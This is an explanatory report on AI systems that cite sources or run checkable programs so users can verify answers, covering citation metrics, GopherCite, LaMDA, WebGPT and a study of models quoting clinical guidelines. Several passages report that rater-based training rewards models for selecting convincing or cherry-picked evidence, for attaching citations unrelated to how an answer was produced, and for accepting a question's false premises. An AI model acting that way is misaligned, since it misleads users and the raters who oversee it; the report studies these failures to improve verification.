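# AI systems that cite sources or run checkable tools so that users can verify their answers

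## What it takes to check an AI system's answer

Many AI systems now attach to their answers a link to a web page, a passage copied from a document, or a short program and its result, so that readers can check an answer without redoing the work behind it. Readers need these additions because of the way language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text.

A language model takes text as input and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. During training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. The model computes its answer from those numbers, so there is no stored page that a reader could open to check it.

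Text generated this way can be fluent but false, an error called hallucination. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, gives the example "The Declaration of Independence was signed in the year". The preceding words are often enough for the model to produce the correct fact from its training, here 1776. When they are not, the model still outputs a next word, and the sentence reads just as well.

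*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' errors to fitting the patterns of language when some facts have no pattern, rather than to producing one word at a time, which people also do when they speak. A person's name, for example, doesn't predict their birthday. On the paper's analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only that training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no mistakes. The paper argues that later tuning doesn't fix this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with a request to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. He was born in autumn, but a reader couldn't tell that any of these dates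 was wrong just by looking at it.

Retrieval and tool calls bring in material from outside the model. Retrieval uses a search engine or an index to fetch documents and places them in the model's input before it answers, so the system has an actual page to show. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as a database query or a few lines of Python code, and separate software runs it and returns the result. The model still writes its answer token by token afterwards, and it can misread the page or miscopy the result. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to models with search.

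### Claims, support, truth and faithfulness

A claim is a single statement in an answer that a person can check as true or false. One sentence may contain several claims. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that cups can be made of glass or plastic, which contains two claims, each perhaps with a different source. The verifiability of a claim is how easily a person can tell from what the system shows whether the claim is true.

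A source supports a claim when someone who reads only that source would accept the whole claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test this by putting "According to" and the source in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. Applying the test can take some reasoning. An encyclopedia paragraph with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, though the paragraph doesn't contain the number 25. Two careful raters could disagree about whether three film running times support a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, because they do so only if the reader can add, knows that those three films make up the trilogy, and assumes that all the times are for the cinema versions.

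Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth, meaning whether a claim matches the world, from their test. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) separated truth from support less strictly in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They trained a model, GopherCite, to quote its evidence, and told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false.

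Faithfulness is whether the model used the cited source to produce the claim, as opposed to attaching it afterwards.

An invented museum shows how these come apart. Suppose that it opened in 1913.

- The town's website has a misprint, 1931, and the answer repeats it with a link to the site. The claim has support and is false.
- The answer gives 1913, with a link to the museum's page of ticket prices. The claim is true and has no support.
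- The model outputs 1913 from its training alone, and other software then searches for a page with that year and attaches it. The claim is true and has support, but the citation is not faithful.

In the last case the reader is not misled about the claim, since the page supports it. But the reader may take the link as a sign that the system works from documents, and then trust it too much on a question where no good document exists. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) likewise distinguishes a cited document that does not support the claim from one that the model did not rely on. A reader who opens the document can detect only the first problem.

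### One question in four forms

Suppose that a health official asks which of two clinics, Ashgrove or Millbrook, had the higher vaccination rate last winter, and by how much. The clinics are invented, and so is the health authority's annual report, which contains this table:

| Clinic | Registered patients | Eligible patients | Vaccinated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgrove | 640 | 515 | 412 |
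| Millbrook | 1,000 | 900 | 657 |

The official means the rate among eligible patients. That is 80% at Ashgrove and 73% at Millbrook, so the right answer is Ashgrove, by 7 percentage points. (Millbrook vaccinated more people, which is a different matter.)

A bare answer gives only the conclusion, such as "Ashgrove, by 7 percentage points." To check it, the official has to find the report and do the whole calculation, so the AI system has saved no work. An official who doesn't check it has no protection against any error, including figures that appear in no source.

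If the answer links to the report, the official no longer has to search for it, but she still has to open it, find the table among perhaps sixty pages, choose the right columns and do the division. The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* calls such links a pain to open and suggests that people very rarely do, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. A reader who checks only that the link leads to the right health authority would not notice if the answer came from the previous winter's table.

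In the third form, the system shows a verbatim quote from the source: "Of 515 eligible patients at Ashgrove, 412 received the vaccine (80%); at Millbrook, 657 of 900 (73%)." Software can confirm by string matching that the quote appears in the report. The official then reads one sentence and subtracts 73 from 80. Menick and colleagues chose quotes over links to whole pages to make the check faster and more specific. However, a quote can mislead without its context. If this one comes from a chapter on an earlier winter, the answer is wrong even though the quote is accurate.

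A paraphrase takes more work to check than a quote. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) note that the reader of a quote only needs to make sure it is not out of context, while the reader of a paraphrase must also make sure it kept the meaning. They had people rate seven systems, ranging from lists of excerpts to free rewriting. Towards the rewriting end, people took up to three times as long to check the cited information, but they also found the answers up to 200% more useful. A designer who insists on quotes therefore gives up some usefulness.

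The fourth form shows the table together with a program:

```
ashgrove  = 412 / 515
millbrook = 657 / 900
print(round(100 * (ashgrove - millbrook), 1))
```

The program prints 7.0. The official compares four numbers with the table and sees that each division uses the eligible patients. She doesn't need to check the arithmetic by hand, though she can rerun the program, because in program-aided models the model writes the code and an interpreter does the computing. If the model had instead divided by the registered patients, 640 and 1,000, the program would have run without an error message and printed -1.3. The answer would have been "Millbrook, by 1.3 percentage points", and rerunning the program would have given the same result. Only a person who read the program with the question in mind would have noticed the mistake.

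None of the four forms protects her against a miscount by the health authority itself.

### Why a calculator is not a second opinion

Anyone can check the arithmetic by rerunning the Python code, because the input and the language's published rules determine the output. A pocket calculator is the simplest case. By the rules of arithmetic, 412 divided by 515 is 0.8, so a calculator that displays anything else is broken.

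If the official asks a second language model whether the answer is correct, she may get "yes" on one try and "no" on another. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, which a one-line program that counts letters returns every time. DeepSeek-V3 was answering a question rather than judging someone else's answer, but language models do both by the same process of prediction.

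Engineers can switch off the random choice among tokens, which makes a model much more likely to give the same verdict when it sees the same input again. But no published rule specifies which verdict should follow from a given input, so a person who doubts the verdict has no standard to check it against. A second model may still be useful for sorting thousands of answers into likely good and likely bad ones, but its output also needs to be checked.

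A tool can also lose the property. A program that reads the clock, draws random numbers or queries a live database may give a different result the next time it runs. Silvello notes that such cases often require citing a query and its result over a changing source, which is harder to identify precisely. If the health authority revises its table, the official can repeat the check only if she has the table as it stood when the program ran.

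### Counting good citations

Liu and colleagues defined two scores for comparing whole systems. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the claim they are attached to.

citation recall = fully supported claims ÷ all claims

citation precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations

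Suppose an answer makes five claims and gives six citations. The first claim has two citations, and each fully supports it. The second and third claims each have one citation that fully supports the claim. The fourth has two citations that lead to irrelevant pages, and the fifth has none. Three of the five claims are fully supported, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%.

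Recall and precision are both necessary because either is easy to raise alone. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. An answer with twenty claims and only one citation, which supported its claim, would have 100% precision but 5% recall.

Liu and colleagues count a citation that supports only part of a sentence towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. In their example, a sentence credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Both citations count because neither page supports the whole sentence, but the two together do.

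Recall also depends on what is counted. Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences, so a sentence with two claims, only one of them supported, fails on recall, whereas counting by claim would give it half credit. They also expected a source for obvious statements such as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Two studies that count differently can therefore report different recall for the same answers. Both scores measure only whether the cited source supports the answer, so the museum's misprinted opening date would count as a success in each.

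Scholars cite for reasons other than verification. Silvello lists credit, which acknowledges the people who did the work, and provenance, which traces where information came from. The official can check the clinic program in a minute, but it contains four bare numbers without naming whoever compiled them, so it does badly on credit. From here on, this report covers only verification.

### Checking an answer without explaining the model

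Interpretability research tries to understand a model by examining its internals. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind research agenda, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) hope that one use of it will be to test whether a model's explanation of its answer is faithful, meaning that it matches the reasoning that produced the answer. In April 2025 they judged the field too young to have made this possible. The official with the clinic program can still check the numbers and the division without knowing why the model wrote those three lines and not others.

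In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI system's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice. For example, a person told only that a maze has a path to the exit must trust the AI system or solve the maze, but can check the answer at a glance if the path is drawn in. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together always did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the system's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results had been published, so the pattern is suggestive but does not test the theory.

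A failed check proves little. If the path drawn through the maze crosses a wall, another path may still exist, just as a claim with a useless citation may still be true. The method also requires a task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and Fok and Weld think most tasks don't meet that requirement. They consider factual questions with an answer in a trusted text an exception, and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend a typical case. No passage or program that a system could show today would settle such a prediction.

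## GopherCite, a model trained to quote its evidence

In 2022 DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built GopherCite to answer factual questions whose answers are already on a web page. It searches the web and gives a short answer alongside a passage copied from one of the pages. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) compared it with Gopher, the language model it was made from, by asking both how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980. Gopher had made up the 1936 date, and nothing in its answer would have warned a reader. Readers can check GopherCite's answer by counting the dates in the quote.

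### What the user saw in three early systems

GopherCite was one of three systems that cited sources and that large laboratories described within about four months. The systems gave users quite different things to check.

Google's chatbot LaMDA attached a web address to some of its replies. It first drafted a reply, then sent queries about the draft to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrote the draft using the results (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). In one conversation, a user asked about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, although he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions took place in the early 1970s. The search results did not support this claim. The model removed it and wrote instead that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned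 to sculpture, with a link to a page in an Australian gallery's online collection. The model's input included the relevant sentence from that page, but the user received only the address and would have had to search the page for the sentence.

Crowdworkers assessed LaMDA's replies at 784 points in conversations. They found a known source for 73.2% of the replies that made statements about the world, and 65% of the replies that needed a link had one. Thoppilan and colleagues call the 65% "citation accuracy", but it differs from citation precision because it counts replies that give a source's address and does not separately test whether the page supports the claim.

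OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which the model operates by writing commands to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. After a quote command, the software looks for the text on the open page, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If it finds the text, it stores it with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model receives the question and the stored quotes, and writes a paragraph with numbers that point to the quotes.

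One randomly chosen question was why society treats certain words as "bad". WebGPT stored five quotes, three of them from the same Vermont Public Radio page, and cited two of the five in its answer. Because the answer rewords and combines the quotes, readers also need to check that it represents them accurately, as with any paraphrase. This check is worth doing because Nakano and colleagues report that the claims WebGPT still made up were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

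GopherCite shows one claim and one quote, with the title of the page. This makes its answers easier to check than those of LaMDA and WebGPT, but each answer has to rest on a single passage. Its research is also cruder, because it passes the user's question to Google Search unchanged, whereas LaMDA and WebGPT write their own search queries and can search several times. But GopherCite can read up to about 4,000 tokens of page text at once, while LaMDA gets only a sentence or two from each search result, so GopherCite has more text to choose a quote from.

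### Answer first, quote second

GopherCite writes its answer and its evidence as one string, in a format Menick and colleagues call inline evidence. The claim goes in angle brackets, the page title in round brackets and the quote in square brackets, with percent signs marking where each part begins and ends. For a question about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quote is a sentence that introduces the characters. Because the format is fixed, software can split the string and show the claim and the quote in separate boxes.

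A language model writes from left to right, so the order of the parts determines how the probability of the whole string breaks down:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that, given the question and the Wikipedia page, the model has a 60% chance of answering "two" and, if it does, a 50% chance of quoting a particular sentence. The chance of getting that answer with that quote is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The equation would hold for any text in two parts. The researchers chose to put the answer first, which lets them measure how likely an answer is without considering any quote. They can also supply a claim from elsewhere and have the model continue with a quote for it.

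The order also matters for faithfulness, because the model writes its answer before the quote, so the quote cannot have led it to that answer. The page may have influenced the answer, since it was in the input from the start, but the format doesn't show whether it did. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quote explains why the model answered as it did, and finding out whether a model uses the sources it cites requires separate tests.

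### How the software forces an exact quote

A model that copies a passage token by token can make mistakes, such as dropping a word. After a first round of extra training, GopherCite copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time on questions it had not trained on. Readers can't rely on quotes that are wrong about a quarter of the time, so DeepMind added constrained sampling, which prevents the model from misquoting. How accurately models copy is still an open question for the 2026 models that quote clinical guidelines.

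GopherCite normally chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000. With constrained sampling, the software keeps track of which part of the format the model is writing and limits the choice accordingly:

- In the claim, it allows any token.
- In the title, it allows only tokens that reproduce the title of one of the retrieved documents.
- In the quote, it blocks every token that would not form part of an unbroken run of text in those documents. The model can continue the passage or close the quote.

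Suppose a page contains the words "hosted the games in 1932 and again in 1980", and the model has copied as far as "hosted the games in". Its training may make 1936 the most likely continuation. The software blocks 1936 because no document contains "hosted the games in 1936", so the model has to continue with 1932.

The claim has no similar safeguard. GopherCite could still answer "three" and attach an accurate quote with two dates in it. It shows the quote so that the user can see such a mismatch.

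The software was a prototype and let some faults through, so in a later stage of training the researchers also subtracted points from any output that had a quote that did not match its page, a title from none of the documents, or no claim.

An exact quote can also be useless as evidence. Menick and colleagues gave plain Gopher some examples of the format and forced its quotes to be exact. On questions that ask for an explanation, raters accepted only 20.7% of the results. Gopher reached 42.1% when a simple program picked the sentences that overlapped most with its answer. The comparison is loose because the second version also selected from eight attempts, but it suggests that choosing the passage is most of the difficulty. DeepMind used human judgement to address that difficulty.

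### Training on people's ratings

Menick and colleagues needed examples of good quoting to train their model, but no existing collection was good enough. For WebGPT, OpenAI had paid people to answer about 6,000 questions with its browser, at around 15 minutes each, or some 1,500 hours in total. The GopherCite team started with a cheaper method. They showed Gopher a few worked examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers with evidence, and paid raters to pick out the good ones.

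The raters judged an answer "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer can meet one criterion without the other. Asked which West Yorkshire town on the River Aire has a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the Castleford Tigers. The raters found this plausible but unsupported, because the sentence mentions neither the river nor the county. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and gave a quote that states this. The raters found this supported but not plausible, because the answer doesn't explain why.

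Raters saw the page's title but not its address, and were instructed not to look anything up. For the training data, the researchers used only raters who agreed with the researchers' own ratings at least 85% of the time. In the first trial, 24 out of 100 met that standard.

The researchers then took Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and continued its training on answers that had passed both criteria. They limited this step, called supervised fine-tuning, to 60 updates of 128 examples each so that the model would learn to quote in the right format but otherwise stay as close as possible to the original Gopher.

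They also trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers to a question a rater would prefer. This reward model gives each answer, together with its quote, a single score. WebGPT has the same kind of reward model, where a one-point lead means that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

GopherCite's reward model learned from 33,242 pairs of answers. The researchers constructed 5,817 of these from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. In some of the constructed pairs, the answers are identical, but one has a real supporting quote and the other has random sentences. To score the answer with the real quote higher, the reward model has to base its score on the evidence as well as the answer.

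The reward model receives the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the page. DeepMind designed it this way so that it would score answers using the same material as the human raters. If the next sentence on the page retracts the quoted claim, neither the raters nor the reward model can detect it, so training had no direct way to discourage quotes taken out of context.

Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself, this process can collapse until the model produces a single type of high-scoring answer. To prevent that, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the predictions of the fine-tuned model:

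loss = α × drift penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement learning loss

Training minimizes the loss. A larger α keeps the model closer to its starting point and preserves more variety, but lowers the reward somewhat. The researchers chose α = 0.1.

The researchers went through the whole cycle four times with questions that have short answers and twice more with questions that need an explanation. Each time, they collected new ratings of the best current models' answers.

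GopherCite also uses the reward model when it answers a user's question. It retrieves up to ten pages and writes up to 64 answers, cycling through the pages and basing each answer on one of them. In a step called reranking, the reward model scores all the answers, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

### How often raters accepted the answers

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on two sets of questions. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google Search, most of which have a short factual answer. ELI5 contains questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers removed every Natural Questions item that overlapped with the training data, which left 307 questions, and reported results for the 115 on which raters had assessed every system. The ELI5 test had 121 questions. The figures below are the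 percentages of answers that a majority of raters found both plausible and supported, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Version | Natural Questions (115) | ELI5 (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, single answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, single answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 ± 6.7 | 66.9 ± 7.0 |
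| Human-made answer and evidence | 83.5 ± 5.7 | none available |

The best version had 80.0% of its answers accepted on Natural Questions, compared with 83.5% for answers and paragraphs that human annotators had chosen from Wikipedia. With only 115 questions, the difference is well within the margin of error. That margin is 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of accepted answers and n is the number of questions. For p = 0.80 and n = 115, the margin is 0.061, so the true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 86%.

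The 80.0% figure may be a little too high. The raters for Natural Questions came from the same pool whose judgements had trained the model, although the researchers recruited new people for ELI5. The researchers also chose 64 and 16 attempts after seeing which numbers gave the best ratings, apparently on these same questions.

Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 64 answers raised the fine-tuned model's score on Natural Questions from 50.4% to 80.0%. The model with reinforcement learning started higher, at 60.9%, but gained less from reranking, perhaps because its answers had become too similar. Its reinforcement learning used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, which may be why it kept its lead on ELI5. Nakano and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning added little to WebGPT when they picked the best of many answers. But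 reranking requires the system to write dozens of answers for each one it shows.

The researchers also paired the human annotators' answers with different quotes. Raters accepted 83.5% of the answers when the quote was the annotators' own paragraph, and 51.3% when it was the sentence from the same Wikipedia page that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer. They accepted 19.1% with the page's first sentence and 3.5% with a random sentence. Since the answers never changed, the raters were reading the evidence and not just approving answers that sounded right.

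In a separate comparison, raters preferred GopherCite's answers to top-voted Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, counting ties as half. This is not directly comparable with WebGPT's 69% against Reddit, because DeepMind used only Reddit answers that contained links, which tend to be better than average, and the two laboratories used different questions, raters and instructions. WebGPT's answers also appeared without their references in its Reddit test. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those people had written with the same browser and references 56% of the time.

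### Saying "I don't know"

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to answer every question, so they added a way for it to decline. If its best answer's reward score falls below a set threshold, the system discards the answer and returns "I don't know". Operators can raise the threshold to get fewer but better answers without retraining the model. The researchers also tried using the probability the model assigned to its answer, but the reward score separated good answers from bad ones more reliably.

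When GopherCite declined to answer about 30% of the questions, raters accepted about 90% of its remaining answers on Natural Questions and about 80% on ELI5. The 90% is higher than the 83.5% for answers made by human annotators, but that figure covers all 115 questions, including the hard ones. A fair test would let people skip questions too, and DeepMind left that for later work.

The threshold withholds good answers along with bad ones. If 80% of the system's answers to the 115 Natural Questions items are acceptable, it gives roughly 92 good answers and 23 bad ones. If it attempts only 80 questions and 90% of its answers are acceptable, the user gets 72 good answers and 8 bad ones, so the system has withheld about 15 bad answers and 20 good ones. On ELI5, where more answers were bad to begin with, the same calculation gives about 23 bad answers withheld and 13 good ones. This tradeoff may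 be worthwhile for a user who would otherwise trust a wrong answer, but a user who reads the quotes benefits less, since she could have spotted some of the bad answers herself.

The threshold can remove only the kinds of error that the reward model can detect. The reward model learned to predict raters' judgments of an answer and its quote, so a false answer that convinces raters is likely to get a high score.

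### The Red Bull answer

TruthfulQA is a set of questions written to elicit misconceptions from people and models. One question is what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and cited a passage that begins "Red Bull's slogan is 'it gives you wings'." Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, even though it is false.

Menick and colleagues had people rate GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions in two ways. Some raters saw each answer with its quote, applied the usual criteria, and found 59.3% plausible and supported. Others saw the same answers without the quotes, next to a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers. They judged only 22.2% both truthful (asserting nothing false) and informative (trying to answer the question).

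Plain Gopher, which gave no evidence, scored 21.2% on the same combined measure, so learning to quote brought no clear improvement. On truthfulness alone, GopherCite scored 22.4%, below Gopher's 31.0%. TruthfulQA treats "I have no comment" as truthful, and Gopher avoided questions more often than GopherCite, which tried to answer 96.9% of them and was usually wrong.

Part of the gap comes from lenient rating. The quote reports what a slogan claims, and a strict reader would say that it does not support the answer at all. The raters' comments show that they noticed the problem, but the training examples had not covered such cases, and they accepted the answer despite the instruction to reject answers they knew to be false. They also accepted GopherCite's answer when it was asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a description of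 the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. But when GopherCite used a joke article to explain the lines on a person's palm and answered "It means you are a heartless pig", the raters rejected the answer on every count.

Requiring a quote also pushes the model towards such answers. Many pages repeat the advertising slogan that an energy drink gives you wings, but hardly any say that it doesn't, so the model has little to quote for the true answer. It scores better for answering "wings" than for giving a correct answer without evidence. This problem doesn't arise where someone has published a rebuttal that the model can quote. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the popular figure of 10%.

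WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Its developers credit this partly to filtering by Microsoft's Bing search engine and partly to their instructions, which asked people to rate each source's trustworthiness. GopherCite's developers did nothing about untrustworthy pages and gave the model whatever Google returned. Source quality may therefore explain some of the difference, but it's hard to say how much because the two systems also started from different models and were tested differently. Untrustworthy sources could mislead WebGPT too. When asked whether a wish made in a dream comes true, it answered that the power of thought can make it so.

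A careful user can catch the Red Bull error from the quote alone, because it contains the word "slogan". She has no such clue when the quoted page presents a false claim as fact, as the museum website does with its misprinted date. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations could worsen this problem by making wrong answers seem authoritative.

### Claims that one quote cannot settle

Menick and colleagues did not think an approved list of sources would solve the problem of unreliable pages. Even Wikipedia has errors and biases, and no list could cover every claim people ask about. They also thought reliable pages would not be enough, because a model can choose misleading passages from them. A quote from a published study looks convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other teams failed to reproduce the result. Where experts or the public disagree, a quote from one side can make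 a disputed view look like settled fact.

The training method may encourage this. Raters see only the evidence the model selected, so training rewards the model for being convincing. Nakano and colleagues identified the same incentive in WebGPT and reported early signs that it also tends to accept a question's assumptions. They asked about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, phrasing each question in a sceptical, a neutral and a believing way, the last including "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" The believing questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though 60 questions were too few to be sure.

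Some true claims have no suitable quote. GopherCite can give only one quote per answer, so it can't support a claim that needs two sources or a step of reasoning between them. Menick and colleagues give the example of a negative claim, that no US president was ever an AI researcher. No page is likely to say this, and proving it from quotes would mean listing every president's occupations. They also give a statistical claim, that less than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam".

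Both laboratories suggested debate as a remedy for cherry-picking. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. One model argues for a claim, another looks for evidence against it, and a person judges between them. If GopherCite quoted a study that others could not reproduce, the opposing model would earn its reward by quoting the failed attempts. The reader would no longer depend on one model's selection of evidence. Debate also makes the claim about presidents manageable. The claim stands unless the opponent finds a single counterexample, and a short quote about one president's career would provide it.

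That last step assumes that the opponent is good at searching. If a weak opponent finds nothing, that proves little, and the person judging can't easily tell how thoroughly it searched. Debate also has part of the Red Bull problem if both sides may use only quotes, because the opponent has no page to cite against the claim that Red Bull gives you wings. Pointing to the word "slogan" in the other side's quote would be an argument, not a quotation, so Menick and colleagues suggest letting models argue from common sense as well. In DeepMind's announcement, they suggest a simpler fix for this case, in which the model could ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of the advertisement. Neither GopherCite nor WebGPT included these proposals.

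Debate does not obviously help with the claim about plants and foam, because an opponent could quote any number of articles that contain the word without showing that they make up 30% of the total. Menick and colleagues say only that statistical claims need stronger methods. Checking this one requires counting the articles, which a short program can do.

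## Current models quoting clinical guidelines

To get exact quotes from a 2022 model, DeepMind had to give it extra training and use software that blocked wrong tokens. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a September 2026 preprint from Johns Hopkins University, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether fourteen newer models from six companies could quote accurately when a prompt just asked them to. Each model had to answer medical questions from published guidelines and attach a word-for-word quote to every claim, so that a nurse or doctor could check the answer without opening another document. Medical chatbots usually cite whole pages or papers instead, and *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* found that the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of models' responses.

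### Questions with answers in the guidelines

Zhang and colleagues used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, covering cardiovascular disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They sampled 74 subsections and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write three questions about each, 222 in all. One question in each set asks for a fact, one asks how to discuss the matter with a patient, and one describes an invented patient. For example, a 62-year-old man with obesity and diabetes has a blood pressure of 145/90, and the model being tested has to classify it. Two clinicians reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions generated with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other suggested new wording for five.

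The test is easier than real use because its questions come from the guidelines. Nurses also ask things that no guideline covers, and a good system then has to detect that it has nothing to quote. Zhang and colleagues call their setup close to a best case and expect that models could do worse where the evidence is missing.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, chose the relevant guideline sections once for each question. All fourteen models received the same sections, so differences in their scores don't come from searching. In three trial runs, the selection included the section the question was based on 92% of the time. The prompt then asked for two or three short sentences, with a marker after each claim containing the section's identifier and a short verbatim quote. It also instructed the model to tell the user if the sections had no answer.

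### The claim funnel

Zhang and colleagues put every answer through a series of checks, which they call the claim funnel, and count the claims that remain after each check.

1. A program removes the citations and splits the answer into sentences. DeepSeek V4 Flash picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program assigns each citation to the nearest claim before it. Claims without a citation drop out.
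3. String matching looks for each quote in the section that the citation names. Claims without a matching quote drop out.
4. DeepSeek V4 Flash compares each claim with its quotes. Claims drop out if the quotes support no part of them, or contradict them.
5. Claims also drop out if the quotes support only some of their points.

The share of claims left at the end is the certified claim rate:

certified claim rate = claims that verbatim quotes fully support ÷ all claims

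This is close to citation recall but stricter, because the quote has to support the claim by itself. It doesn't help if the missing detail is in the next paragraph of the same guideline. Like Liu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues count whole sentences.

The checks for citations and exact quotes follow fixed rules. The matching program ignores differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation style, and removes the guideline's own reference numbers. It also accepts a quote with an ellipsis in the middle if the pieces appear in the section in the same order. This is risky because the omitted text could include a "not", but most of the models rarely quoted this way.

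A quote can also match and still differ from the guideline, because the program checks quotes from tables and figures against GPT-4o's transcriptions of them. If GPT-4o transcribed a dose incorrectly, a model could quote the wrong dose and pass.

A model judges which sentences make a claim and how far a quote supports each claim. To judge support, DeepSeek V4 Flash receives only the question, the claim and its quotes. The question counts only as background, so if it gives the patient's age, for example, the quote doesn't have to repeat it. The final verdict is the majority of three attempts.

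### From 98% to 37%

The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remained after each check. Anthropic makes Claude Opus 5, a large model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one. GPT-5.4 is from OpenAI.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 658 | 536 | 345 |
| With a citation | 98.0% | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| With a verbatim quote | 98.0% | 98.3% | 56.5% |
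| At least partly supported | 97.7% | 98.3% | 47.0% |
| Fully supported (certified claim rate) | 37.1% | 75.6% | 24.9% |
| Fully supported after a search for missing evidence | 85.1% | 92.7% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 645 of its 658 claims. The quote supported at least part of the claim in all but two of those cases, but it supported the whole claim in only 244, or 37.1% of all 658 claims.

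For 345 claims, the quotes supported one part but didn't mention another. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash all the sections that Claude Opus 5 had received for each of these claims and asked it to copy out a passage that supplied the missing evidence. It returned passages for 316 claims, and string matching confirmed that these passages were in the guidelines. Adding these 316 claims to the earlier 244 gives 560 out of 658, or 85.1%.

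So Claude Opus 5 probably did not invent most of the details missing from its quotes, since the evidence was in its input and it quoted something else. The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because the human annotators checked the verdicts on the original quotes but not those on the recovered passages. Of the remaining 98 claims, 13 had no verbatim quote, two had quotes that supported no part of them, and 54 exaggerated a point in their quotes. The other 29 contained a detail that the search couldn't find in the guidelines, and these are the most likely to be made up.

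GPT-5.4 quoted just as accurately and chose much better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at the quoting step, since only 69.0% of its quotes matched the source. It also tended to add summaries without citations and often put the quoted text into its sentences instead of writing a claim first, so only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims. Its low score is partly due to how badly it followed the format.

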